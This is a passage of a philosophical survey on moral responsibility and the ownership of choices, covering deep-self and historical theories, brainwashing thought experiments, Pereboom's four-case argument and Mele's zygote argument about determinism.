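Arpaly had objected with the example of Lynn, who discovers that she is a lesbian and wishes she weren't. A sympathetic professor would tell her to accept who she is, but much of the philosophical literature would lead her to conclude that her desires are not truly hers. Gorman answers that "deep self" can mean either a person's most authentic desires, which can include hidden longings, or the states with authority to speak for her when she acts. Gorman holds that only the second matters for responsibility, so Lynn's desires may be an authentic part of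 her even if they lack this authority. The distinction is useful but doesn't remove the difficulty, because if Lynn willingly acted on her desires while disapproving of them, we would not think she was acting under compulsion. She would be in Huck's position, and an account that requires endorsement would misdescribe her too.

Gorman's most original argument is that philosophers who dismiss people's reports that a condition feels alien to them as confused or self-serving may be doing these people an injustice by not giving their testimony the weight it deserves. Josh Hanagarne, who has Tourette's syndrome, writes that he thought of it as a separate being, a parasite he called Misty. Abi Flynn, who has misophonia, a condition in which harmless repetitive sounds cause intense distress, writes that it "felt like being possessed". A feeling of alienation is evidence that a motive is alien, though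 it does not prove it, any more than a feeling of identification proves that a motive is one's own. A theory should explain why some people feel so persistently alienated from their tics and so rarely from their meanness.

Zhang, in *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse*, summarises Gorman's account as saying that an action is attributable to an agent if she would, on reflection, at least partly approve of it. Huck might pass this test. In the novel he asks himself whether he would feel better if he had given Jim up, and admits he would feel just as bad. The unwilling addict, as Frankfurt describes him, would probably not approve of taking the drug at all.

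Illness also suggests that ownership comes in degrees. Many people with Tourette's feel an urge building up before a tic and can hold the tic back for a while, with growing discomfort. Such a tic is more voluntary than a heartbeat but less voluntary than a decision to wave. Gorman allows that someone can be alienated from an urge and still be partly responsible for acting on it, because they remain responsible for managing it. A man with misophonia, for example, may be unable to prevent his rage at the sound of chewing but able to leave the room before he shouts.

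A scale of ownership could measure at least two things that don't always go together. One is how much of the person opposes the motive, and in the unwilling addict nearly everything does. The other is how much of the person takes part in the action. Someone with severe depression may stay in bed all day without inner conflict because the cares that would have opposed it are no longer active. Arpaly and Schroeder can describe both people, since a motive may be poorly integrated because it conflicts with deep states or because it is itself shallow. We should still distinguish how fully a motive is someone's own from how hard it is to escape, since JoJo's cruelty may be entirely his even if he would find it very hard to escape.

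Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith doubt that ownership deserves so much attention. In *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* they criticise the view that a desire is one's own if one ratifies it at a higher level. They argue that beliefs can be one's own in the same sense, but that the view doesn't extend to beliefs. They also argue that it confuses the desires a person happens to have as her own with those she would need to be autonomous. A stingy man who says that his stinginess isn't really him is usually fooling himself, and Sayre-McCord and Smith want to leave room for people who see accurately that they differ from what they would want to be "without treating their shortcomings as alien".

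They conclude that we should judge whether someone acts autonomously by asking whether she has reason to have her desires and beliefs and to act on them. Huck does well by that standard, because he has excellent reason to care about Jim, even though he doesn't know it. If they are right, the priority claim faces an unexpected problem, because ownership might matter more than determinism and still matter less than being right about what to do. Wolf thought something close to this.

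### Being responsible for one's deep self

The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey *Personal Autonomy* points out that self-government does not depend on any grasp of right and wrong, so an autonomous wrongdoer may not be to blame. Zhang (2023), in *Your Self is Deeper Than You Think*, tries to close this gap between ownership and accountability. Zhang thinks standard theories excuse some people they should blame and blame others they should excuse. They excuse a man with a stomach ulcer who resolves to avoid spicy food and then, out of weakness, heaps red pepper on his dinner. They blame JoJo, Susan Wolf's example of a man raised by a sadistic dictator to share his father's values.

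Zhang proposes that someone is accountable for a wrong only if she has a deep self *for which she is responsible*. The wrong need not express that self, so the man with the ulcer is no longer a counterexample. Zhang understands the deep self mainly through what a person "deeply values". To value something deeply, a person must judge it good, desire it mainly for the reasons that make it seem good to her, and respond to it emotionally. It must also help make her who she is in some area of life. Someone who regularly eats ice cream sandwiches because he thinks they are good does not yet value them deeply, but a connoisseur who studies them and would be upset to lose access to them does.

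A person can become responsible for her deep self by *aspiring* to a different one, which means taking steps to acquire and live by values she doesn't yet have. She may also be responsible if she never aspired to be different, as long as she was able to, had the time and opportunity, and her failure to do so was her own doing.

Zhang illustrates this by giving JoJo two siblings with the same upbringing. JoJo could aspire to be different, but his indoctrination keeps him from properly encountering other values. His sister Dodo works with outsiders, recognises that their values differ from hers, and never considers changing. Their brother Momo does the same work, but indoctrination prevented him from developing the ability to take in other values. Only Dodo is fully to blame. Wolf and her critics disagreed about whether JoJo is ignorant or incapable. Zhang's account improves on that debate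 by allowing either to excuse him, provided he had no real chance to overcome it.

The opportunity Zhang has in mind includes a stable home, education, health care and a just society. Since hardly anyone has had all of these, the requirement must come in degrees, as Zhang accepts blameworthiness does. It is also unclear how a person could first shape herself responsibly, since she did not shape the self she begins with. Zhang denies that responsibility for oneself must come from earlier responsible actions, which would restart Aristotle's regress, and suggests that some kinds of self-shaping help create responsible agency, but the details still have to be worked out.

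### The two cases and determinism

The accounts mostly agree about the addict and disagree about Huck. The table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Account | What ownership or accountability depends on | Does the unwilling addict own his act? | Does Huck own his lie? | Does it require or exclude determinism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velleman | The desire to act for reasons backs the motive | No | No, since he thinks the reasons favour turning Jim in | Neither |
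| Bratman | A policy of treating the desire as a reason, which no other policy challenges | No | Not as a self-determined act | Neither |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | The motive is deep and fits the rest of the personality | Only slightly, unless the addiction has taken over his life | Yes, to a high degree | Neither |
| Smith | The act reflects an evaluative judgement that the person can be asked to defend | No | Yes, if he has an unstated judgement that Jim matters | Neither |
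| Sripada | A care influences the person in favour of the act | No, if the craving moves him independently of his cares | Yes | Neither |
| Gorman | The person would at least partly approve on reflection | No, though he may be partly responsible for managing the urge | Probably | Neither |
| Zhang | For blame, a deep self that the person is responsible for and can use to regulate her behaviour | He is not accountable if he cannot regulate the craving | No verdict, because the account covers only blame | Left open |

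Most of these accounts need causes of some kind. The desire Velleman describes must add its force to a motive, and the care Sripada describes must influence what the person does. But a cause can influence a result without guaranteeing it, as Foot pointed out in her reply to Hobart, so none of these accounts requires determinism. The first six don't exclude it either. Huck's concern for Jim could be deep, respond to what Jim is like, and move Huck to lie, whether or not the distant past had determined that he would.

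This supports the separability claim, though less strongly than the number of theories might suggest, because many of these philosophers wanted an account that would avoid the dispute about alternatives. The objections to their accounts are better evidence, because they do not depend on determinism either. The cases of the estranged woman, the lifelong addict and the altered Huck raise the same problems whether or not determinism is true.

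Zhang's account differs in requiring that a person's failure to aspire not result from something beyond her control. On this account, Dodo is to blame because she has met other values and ignored them, which was her own doing. An incompatibilist will say that if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fixed her indifference, and they were as far beyond her control as the indoctrination was beyond Momo's. A compatibilist will answer that Dodo had an ability that Momo lacked and didn't use it. Zhang deliberately leaves this dispute unsettled.

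## Whether ownership requires the right history, since the 1990s

Most of these accounts, unlike Zhang's, make ownership depend only on how a person's mind is arranged when she acts. On this structural view, someone who could rearrange a whole mind overnight could give his victim a will of her own. Suppose he implants a desire, a second-order volition that endorses it, values and cares that support it, and complete satisfaction with the result. When the victim acts on the desire, she meets nearly every condition that Frankfurt and his successors proposed. Defenders of the historical view think the choice still isn't hers, because ownership also depends on how her mind came to be arranged that way.

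The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with everyday comparisons. An object's weight doesn't depend on how the object came to have it. But a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and a perfect copy of a dollar bill is counterfeit if the wrong people printed it. On the historical view, a value can likewise have something wrong with it that nobody could find by examining it as it is now.

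### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele introduced the best-known example in 1995. Cyr retells a later version in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy. She has thought critically about these values for years and believes that long days in the office would destroy the richness of her life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Afterwards Beth stays late at the office to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done before.

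That evening Ann and Beth are alike in every respect that matters to Frankfurt or Watson. Each wants to be moved by her desire to work, and each thinks the work worth doing. Yet Ann's long hours seem to be her own in a way that Beth's are not. If that is right, the difference must lie in their histories, because they do not now differ in any relevant way.

The example doesn't show which feature of Beth's past matters. Someone else planned the change, she did not consent to it, it happened suddenly, it destroyed values she had worked out for herself, and it gave her no chance to assess the new ones. Historical accounts differ over which of these facts is basic.

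### Would she have objected?

The American philosopher John Christman had already proposed a test based on the person's own view of how her desire arose. According to Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012), Christman started from the theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, which also appealed to higher-order attitudes, and added a historical component to deal with their problems. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman pointed out that conditioning could give someone a coherent and integrated set of desires that was entirely somebody else's work. He concluded that no amount of integration could make desires a person's own.

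Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's conditions. Roughly, a person is autonomous, or self-governing, with respect to a desire if

1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to the process, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
2. her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection; and
3. her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

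Christman accepted that nobody is self-made, so the test does not require a person to have created the desire herself. He also declined to list forbidden processes. For any process on such a list, he argued, we can imagine someone who would autonomously want her choices formed that way. A mild example is a smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a distaste for tobacco. Hypnosis often makes us doubt that a motive is someone's own, but she arranged to have this distaste.

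Christman's test was originally about desires, but in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993) he said he hoped it would apply to values and character traits too. Beth's case then raises the problem of *when* she should reflect. She would have fought the brainwashing beforehand, but afterwards she judges it by Ann's values and may think the dean did her a favour, and her thinking may be clear, rational and honest. If this later approval counts, implanted values can pass the test because they lead her to approve of how she got them. Christman was aware of this danger, and criticised a similar test of Robert Young's because severe enough conditioning could secure a person's approval even after she learned about it.

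Relying on Beth's earlier view gives the expected answer about her, but it seems to give the wrong one about ordinary changes of heart. A student who despises commerce might take over her parents' shop and, after ten years, love running it. At twenty she would have resisted this change, but it would be strange to say that her love of the shop isn't hers. Christman could instead consult her view at each stage, since her resistance presumably faded as she learned more about the work. But a patient brainwasher could also proceed by small steps, each acceptable to the person the previous step had produced. Christman would then have to exclude the brainwasher by the second condition, so his answer would depend mostly on his account of what inhibits reflection.

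### Bypassing

Mele's own account concerns what a person's capacities contributed to forming her values, whether or not she approves of those values. People rarely choose their values outright, but they can test a value against experience, criticise it, and encourage or discourage it in themselves. A process *bypasses* these capacities for control over one's mental life if it produces a value without using them. In 1995 Mele held that someone who has self-control and deliberates well can still fail to be autonomous if such a process gave her values she cannot shed.

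The shopkeeper had ten years to find out whether the work suited her, while Beth had no such opportunity. This seems to explain the difference between them better than anything they would say about their pasts. It also means the dean's intentions aren't essential, because a brain injury that happened to turn Beth into a copy of Ann would have bypassed Beth's capacities just as completely.

Not every secret influence has this effect. Mele describes Carl, who has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. Carl usually resists his urges but gives in about one day in ten. For fun, somebody flashes a subliminal message that gives him an urge of the usual strength, and he gives in. Mele thinks Carl is plausibly responsible if he would have been responsible for giving in to a natural urge. Carl had no part in producing the urge, but the message didn't change his values or self-control.

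Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, defends a narrower condition, which he first stated in 2019. It says that someone is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

1. For years, her values prevented her from acquiring even a desire to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, suddenly replaced them with values that make the action attractive.
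4. Her new values leave her unable to refrain, in the sense in which Luther could do no other, or else only the new values give her the ability to refrain.

The condition applies to an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind and wakes up one morning with the values of a ruthless killer. Mele uses the condition to argue that structural views are false, but he doesn't offer it as a complete theory of responsibility. It leaves open, for example, what to say about someone whose manipulation began before she had any settled values to lose.

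### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza (1998) applied the idea of ownership to the way an action comes about, which they call its *mechanism*. Ordinary deliberation and unreflective habit are examples. On their theory, responsibility requires *guidance control*, which means acting from one's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Frankfurt's Jones could not have done otherwise, but he has guidance control because his own deliberation produced his decision and Black did nothing.

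A mechanism's responsiveness to reasons consists of *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the capacity to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates these with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz. She would not stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, something would be wrong with her grasp of reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require *regular* receptivity, so the reasons a person recognises must form an intelligible pattern, and some of them must be moral. If Matilda hears that her mother has been badly hurt, and says that she ought to go and help but is having too much fun, she is receptive to this reason but does not react to it.

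Fischer and Ravizza require only *weak* reactivity, which means that in some possible situation the same mechanism would lead a person to act differently because of a reason to do so. If they required people to react to every good reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible for it.

Mele tested this with the example of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years and made him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred would have left the house if it had been on fire, so he seems reactive enough. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that he is responsible for staying at home, though they would not blame him. They think that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any reason it registers. This is doubtful in Fred's case, because his fear of fire may overcome his fear of going out even if his love for his daughter cannot.

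The historical part of the theory explains what makes a mechanism a person's own. Fischer and Ravizza say that she makes it her own by *taking responsibility* for it, which has three conditions:

1. She sees herself as an agent whose choices and actions have effects in the world.
2. She sees herself as a fair target of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude when she acts from that mechanism.
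3. She bases these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way.

A child normally meets these conditions by growing up. She learns that pushing her brother makes him cry, and that people get angry with her for it and thank her when she helps. She gradually comes to accept that these responses are fair. In Frankfurt's Tanner Lectures, by contrast, a person can take responsibility for their character whatever their past.

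The theory's implications for Beth are less clear. According to the encyclopedia, Fischer and Ravizza can easily explain why she isn't responsible, since she did not acquire the sources of her action for herself. But the brainwashers changed her values, and she may still deliberate by a mechanism she took responsibility for years ago. David Zimmerman urged Fischer to add a condition about how people form their values. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith* (2006), Fischer declined, arguing that responsibility is a matter of how we play the cards we are dealt. He thought someone could be responsible even if the origin of her values made it wrong to blame her. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, however, Fischer also used the ownership condition to argue that a victim of direct manipulation is not responsible.

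### Implanting the belief that one is responsible

If brainwashers can install values, they can presumably also install the belief that one is an agent and a fair target of resentment. The third condition is meant to exclude such a belief, because it isn't based on the person's evidence in an appropriate way. But critics ask why the belief's origin should matter if the belief itself is the same.

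Mele supports the point with the example of Phil, who has believed for years, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is a fair target of the reactive attitudes. He is nevertheless kind and often helps build houses for charity. One night, surgeons implant the belief that his reasoning was faulty and that he is a fair target after all. The next morning he spends several hours building as usual, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him credit just because surgeons gave him that belief. The example suggests that the origin of a person's view of herself matters much less than the origin of her values. It doesn't show that implanted values are harmless, because Phil's kindness still comes from his own past.

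One may also wonder why responsibility should require such a view of oneself. Phil rejected it before the operation, so Fischer and Ravizza had to say that he was not responsible for his good deeds. In their reply to Mele, they compared him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and becomes passive about where his boat goes. But unlike the sailor, Phil can and does control what he does. The requirement has worse results for wrongdoers, because it would excuse a man who refuses to see himself as answerable for the harm he does, when that refusal is sometimes part of what we blame him for.

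### Accepting the consequence

Frankfurt accepted what the historical theorists found unbelievable, that if someone does what he wants to do and is wholeheartedly behind it, then for the purposes of responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". He did require the person's attitudes to be fairly well integrated with the rest of his mind. But he held that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for what the character led him to do. This goes further than his remark about the addict whom somebody else had addicted, because here the manipulator also supplies the person's endorsement of his desires.

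His reason was that we are all inevitably shaped by circumstances beyond our control, whether they come from natural forces or other people's designs. This is true, but it doesn't follow that all such circumstances affect ownership in the same way. A pupil controls neither the teacher who gives her reasons nor the surgeon who rewires her brain, but only the teacher gives her something to assess.

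Other structural theorists offer better support. Bratman imagined a neurosurgeon who secretly gives him a harmonious hierarchy of desires that also responds strongly to reasons. He said we should criticise the surgeon, but it doesn't follow that she has failed to create a responsible agent. David Brink describes Fig, whose psychosis gives her paranoid delusions about a Professor Plum. Manipulators bypass her agency and make her fully responsive to reasons, and she then kills him. Brink thinks she is as responsible as any other killer. Many of us would hold her responsible if a doctor had restored her reason without her consent, so bypassing someone's agency can't always excuse them. Mele's 2019 condition is consistent with this, because it applies only when manipulation replaces long-standing values for which the person was responsible.

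Instant agents come into existence fully formed, with no past. Mele's example is Athena, who magically appears with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and the power to give any of them up. If she immediately acts on values she could have given up, it is hard to say what she lacks for her choice to be her own. Followers of Donald Davidson would answer that she lacks thoughts, because he held that thoughts get their content partly from a creature's past interactions with the world.

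Mele tried to avoid this difficulty by inventing "minutelings". Scientists grow a cloned body that stays unconscious for years, then give it a copy of a real person's psychology, including apparent memories. The minuteling, which can live for no more than a minute, wakes up and faces a serious moral decision. Mele says he does not know whether it is responsible for what it decides.

These beings are a problem for *positive* historical conditions, which require a certain kind of past, such as Fischer and Ravizza's process of taking responsibility. Athena can still meet a *negative* condition like Mele's, which requires only that certain things did not happen, because she had no earlier values for anyone to destroy. Mele therefore prefers the negative condition, and this seems wise. But a structural theorist can then ask why Beth's new values are any less her own than Athena's are. Mele can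 point to what Beth lost. That loss shows that the dean wronged her, but Mele needs a further argument to show that the values he gave her aren't now her own.

### Coherence and the ideal narrator

In *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, Matheson (2018) tries to explain our reactions to manipulation without a historical condition. He proposes that someone owns a mental item, such as a desire or a mechanism, if and only if it is part of, or partly grounded by, a coherent set of psychological states. The set includes memories, emotions and plans as well as desires and values. Coherence doesn't require consistency, so a man who both wants to give to charity and wants not to can own both desires.

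Matheson explains coherence by imagining an ideal narrator who knows everything in a person's mind at the time and tries to tell an intelligible story about why she acted. In one of his examples, a stage hypnotist promises to cure Larry's fear of clowns but instead implants a few mental states that make him rob a bank the next day. Larry wants to rob it, endorses this desire and responds to reasons. But the narrator can say little more than that he wanted to, because nothing in Larry's memories, other values or plans leads to a robbery. Matheson concludes that Larry doesn't own the states that moved him. Harry robs banks regularly, and the hypnotist only makes his usual reasons more vivid. The narrator can easily explain Harry's robbery, so Matheson thinks Harry owns it.

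The narrator uses the person's memories, which may be false, so the condition also applies to agents created in an instant. Matheson compares such agents to a cake, which normally takes time to make but would still be a cake if a god created it in an instant.

Matheson's hardest case is a later version of Beth. An exceptionally sweet woman, she wakes up with a serial killer's values and kills her neighbour. She still remembers a lifetime of kindness, which Matheson argues would make the narrator's story a muddle. If the manipulators replace her memories too, the story makes sense, and he accepts that the killer owns the act. But he thinks we should then regard her as a different person from the sweet Beth, at least when we assign responsibility. In his view, we resist blaming the killer because we are still thinking of the sweet Beth.

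This explains Larry's case well but Beth's less well, because it implies that more thorough manipulation can make its victim *more* responsible. Matheson admits in a note that one false memory, perhaps of a religious conversion, might be enough to make sweet Beth's story coherent while leaving her the same person. He compares her to Paul, whose experience on the road to Damascus explains his change of character, and accepts that she would be responsible for the killing. It is hard to believe that planting one more falsehood in her mind would make the murder hers. Christman's point about integrated desires applies here too, since a manipulator can also make his victim coherent.

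### Less responsible, or not responsible at all

Cyr argues that history can reduce someone's responsibility but cannot remove it. Every child starts with values she had no control over. If people are ever responsible for anything, she must at some point become responsible for acting on values that are still entirely a matter of luck. Cyr sees no relevant difference between this child and the brainwashed Beth, and concludes that Beth can be responsible too.

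Mele replies that even a young child has usually had some influence over his values. His example is Mickey, a kind little boy about to do the first thing for which he will be responsible. Mickey has already learned from the consequences of what he does and changed his behaviour accordingly. If manipulators gave him a little rascal's values overnight and he was gleefully unkind the next morning, blaming him would seem unfair. Cyr answers that Mickey wasn't yet responsible for any of this learning, so it can't affect how much of his character is due to luck. Cyr's argument is consistent, but it is hard to give up the judgement that blaming Mickey would be unfair.

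Cyr can accommodate some of it, because he thinks responsibility varies with control, and control decreases as luck increases. On his view, Beth is responsible for staying late to review the manuscript, but less so than Ann, who helped shape her own values. Beth's responsibility grows as she tests her new values and comes to endorse them. Cyr therefore doesn't need to draw a sharp line between Carl's subliminal message and wholesale brainwashing. But his view also implies that a naturally generous woman deserves less credit for her gifts than one who made herself generous, which not everyone will accept.

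Watson had described a real case of this kind in 1987. Robert Harris, who had grown up amid abuse and cruelty, callously murdered two boys. Watson observed that knowing such a history makes us ambivalent about blaming Harris, even if it did not incapacitate him. Cyr would explain this ambivalence by saying that Harris is less responsible than he first seems. Craig Agule suggests instead that blame and sympathy are both fitting but conflict, so we can feel torn about someone who is fully responsible. Neither explanation implies that Harris's past makes his callousness any less his own.

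### What a deterministic history can include

Historical theorists ask how a person acquired her values, which is a different question from the incompatibilist's question of whether the past determined them. If determinism is true, the causes of Ann's devotion to philosophy and of the dean's plot both go back to before her birth. Ann may still have developed her values by assessing them over many years, while Beth received hers overnight. And Beth's new values would be no more her own if the brainwashing had worked only by chance.

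The historical conditions of Christman, Mele, and Fischer and Ravizza rule out some deterministic histories but not others. A determined person can apparently meet these conditions, so they don't refute the separability claim. Mele does not commit himself to compatibilism, and he argues that compatibilists and incompatibilists who believe in responsibility should both accept a historical condition.

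But the claim does become harder to defend. Frankfurt could say that distant causes don't matter to ownership, deterministic or not. Someone who accepts a historical condition has to explain why it matters that a cause bypassed Beth's capacities but doesn't matter that earlier causes fixed how Ann would use hers. An incompatibilist can also raise the same objection about Ann as about Dodo, that she had no real opportunity to change if the past had settled that she would not. The best reply is that Ann's capacities did affect what she came to value, so nothing bypassed them. That reply is not enough if ownership requires that she could have come to value something else.

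A manipulator could also supply the history that these theories require. He might arrange a child's whole upbringing, rather than change an adult overnight, so that she examines her values, embraces them and takes responsibility for herself, exactly as he planned. His plan works through her capacities, so it need not bypass them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns that a historical condition does not automatically protect compatibilists from manipulation arguments. The four-case and zygote arguments use plans of this sort. A compatibilist who requires the right history must either accept that the child grows up to be responsible for what the planner intended her to do, or find something wrong with her history that is not also wrong with every deterministic one.

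## Whether manipulation cases show that determinism matters after all, 2001 to 2026

Incompatibilists use examples like the child with the planned upbringing to argue that no account of ownership, structural or historical, can make a determined agent responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the general form of such a manipulation argument, which runs roughly:

1. Someone whom others have manipulated into doing something is not responsible for it, even if she meets every condition that compatibilists have proposed.
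2. Someone whose action the past and the laws of nature determine in the ordinary way does not differ from her in any relevant respect.
3. So nobody whose action is determined is responsible for it.

If the argument is sound, owning a choice is not enough for responsibility in a deterministic world, and Frankfurt was wrong to call the question of determinism a red herring. Michael McKenna named the two ways of resisting the argument. Philosophers who take the *soft line* reject the second premise and look for a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism. Those who take the *hard line* reject the first premise and hold that the manipulated person is responsible, or at least that it is not clear she isn't.

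The first premise cannot cover every kind of manipulation. Coates (2007), in *Manipulation and Hard Compatibilism*, contrasts a hypnotist who makes someone cluck like a chicken with a gangster who offers a desperate young man $2,500 to commit a murder, knowing that the sum will be enough. The person who clucks is not responsible, but most of us would blame the young man. Incompatibilists also cannot rely on manipulation that damages the victim's ability to deliberate, because determinism does no such damage and the second premise would then be false. They need a case in which the victim keeps all the capacities that compatibilists care about and still seems not responsible. Derk Pereboom and Alfred Mele devised the two best-known cases of this kind.

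### Professor Plum

Pereboom introduced his four-case argument in 1995, gave it its standard form in 2001 and revised it in 2014. Caruso, in *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, summarises the latest version. In every case Professor Plum decides to kill a woman called White for his own advantage, and does so. He also meets the conditions that four kinds of compatibilist have proposed:

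- **Hume.** The decision is in character, since selfish reasons generally weigh heavily with Plum, and the desire that moves him is not irresistible.
- **Frankfurt.** Plum wants to kill White and wants that desire to be his will.
- **Fischer and Ravizza.** His deliberation responds to reasons. If he had expected the murder to cost him more, he would not have decided on it.
- **Wallace.** He has the general ability to grasp moral reasons and act on them, and he typically does so when the selfish reasons against it are weak.

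The process in his brain is also the same each time. The cases differ only in how he came to be in that state.

1. In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about his situation. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill White. Without the button he would not have killed her.
2. In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, intending that he would make this decision in his present circumstances.
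3. In Case 3, there are no neuroscientists. The people among whom Plum grew up trained him to reason this way before he was able to prevent or change the training.
4. In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything.

Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He challenges compatibilists to find a difference between any two neighbouring cases that could make Plum responsible in the later one. The obvious difference between Cases 1 and 2 is how long the scientists' work takes to have its effect, and he thinks it can't matter whether that is a few seconds or forty years. He sees nothing in Case 3 that would make Plum responsible if he is not responsible in Case 2. In Case 4 no other people bring about the decision, but Pereboom denies that this is relevant. He asks us to replace the neuroscientists with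 a machine that arose by chance and has no designer. Plum would still seem not to be responsible. Pereboom concludes that the best explanation for all four cases is that factors beyond Plum's control causally determine his decision.

Pereboom uses "responsible" to mean that Plum would deserve blame just because he did something he understood to be wrong, and not because blaming him would do any good. He calls this *basic desert*. It is a form of accountability, so Pereboom can accept that the murder shows what Plum is like. He is therefore arguing against the claim that owning a choice is enough to make someone accountable for it.

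Whether it also threatens the separability claim depends on why we excuse Plum in Case 1. If we excuse him because the decision isn't really his, and the cases do not differ, then nobody in a deterministic world ever owns a choice. But we might instead think that the decision is his and that he still doesn't deserve blame for it. This second description is much more natural by Case 4, because it would be very odd to tell an ordinary selfish murderer that his selfishness was not his own.

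The cases also differ from one another by unequal amounts. In Case 2 somebody intends Plum to kill White, whereas in Case 3 his community has encouraged selfishness without anyone intending this murder. Case 3 also resembles the story of JoJo, whose blameworthiness philosophers dispute, and Plum is easier to blame than JoJo because he can understand moral reasons. A compatibilist can therefore excuse Plum in Case 2 and still hold him responsible in Case 3, provided she can explain why another person's plan should affect his responsibility.

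### Rebuilding the first case

Pereboom's argument depends on a firm judgement about Case 1, and critics have directed much of their criticism at that case. In the 2001 version, the neuroscientists had created Plum and were "directly producing his every state from moment to moment". Demetriou (2012), in *Free Will Fundamentals*, argues that this description is ambiguous about what causes what, and that compatibilists can answer the argument on every reading.

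If the scientists alone produce each of Plum's thoughts, his earlier thoughts do not cause his later ones, just as one frame of a film does not cause the next, so he is not deliberating. We excuse him because he isn't acting, and determinism does not put the rest of us in that position. If Plum's own thoughts do lead to his decision and the scientists merely contribute, he is an agent, but it is less obvious that he is not to blame. Demetriou goes on to argue that every workable reading of the case involves manipulation that suppresses Plum's agency, so a compatibilist can take the soft line throughout.

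Pereboom tries to avoid this problem in the 2014 version by limiting the manipulation to a single press of a button. Fischer still objected that in Case 1 Plum does not own the mechanism that produces his decision, although he could own it, and be responsible, in Case 2. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom answers by comparing the button to everyday influences that are just as direct and brief. A bad smell can make people judge others more harshly. People may also behave badly after their team loses, or be unusually generous just after a journal accepts their paper. Nobody concludes that these people have stopped being agents or that their reasoning is no longer theirs.

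Pereboom then has the scientists work out that 15 "egoistic strength units" are exactly enough to guarantee that Plum will decide to kill White in these circumstances. Units are expensive, so they induce only 15. If Plum had just heard that he was getting an unexpectedly large pay rise, the decision would have taken 16, and he would have let White live. So the influence isn't irresistible, and his reasoning would have responded to a change in his reasons.

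Eddy Nahmias suggested that when we imagine Case 1, we may assume that the scientists would have increased the dose if Plum had been a little kinder. Our judgement about Case 1 might then reflect an assumption that does not hold in Case 4, an ordinary deterministic world where nothing would overrule Plum in this way. Pereboom rules out this possibility by stipulating that the scientists' equipment cannot produce more than 15 units.

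These repairs answer the objections about agency, but they also weaken the judgement the argument relies on. The more the button's effect resembles that of a bad smell, the less obvious it is that Plum has an excuse. Mele's Carl seems responsible for eating the snack that a subliminal message tempted him to eat. The new Plum differs from Carl mainly in that the influence on him guarantees the result. Pereboom recognises that some readers may waver, and asks them to remember that the scientists correctly calculated what would guarantee the murder and then did it. But the dispute between compatibilists and incompatibilists is about whether such a guarantee excuses anyone. The story adds only that somebody intended the result, and Pereboom says this is not essential.

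Some philosophers still defend the soft line about Case 1 by arguing that direct interference destroys agency. Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* relies on the idea of a deviant causal chain, in which an intention leads to the intended result by the wrong route. Suppose the dinner guest decides to wave her glass away, and a scientist monitoring her brain sees the decision and moves her arm for her. Her arm does what she intended, but another person's action comes between her decision and the movement, so it is doubtful that she waved. Buckareff argues that direct manipulation makes a process deviant in this way, so the victim isn't exercising intentional agency at all. Ordinary deterministic causes do not have this effect.

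If Buckareff is right, the question of Plum's responsibility in Case 1 doesn't arise, because he hasn't really decided anything. This is hard to accept in the version with the button. If a smell made Plum's reasoning just as egoistic, he would still be an agent, and it is unclear why a scientist producing the same effect would change that. The argument also applies only to manipulators who interfere directly, so it doesn't help compatibilists with one who finishes his work before his victim has a mind.

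### Diana and Ernie

Mele's zygote argument (2006) is about a manipulator of that kind. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe. She works out from this that a zygote with a certain arrangement of atoms, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into a man who will judge, after rational deliberation, that it is best to do something that brings the event about. She puts the atoms together and does not intervene again.

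The man is called Ernie. Thirty years later he is mentally healthy and exceptionally self-controlled, he reasons well from good information, and nobody compels him to do anything. If he has any values that he could not give up, they have no part in motivating the act. He does it for his own reasons, exactly as Diana foresaw. Mele's argument can be put like this:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for anything he does.
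2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele does not himself conclude that compatibilism is false, but this argument is one of the things that keep him from accepting it.

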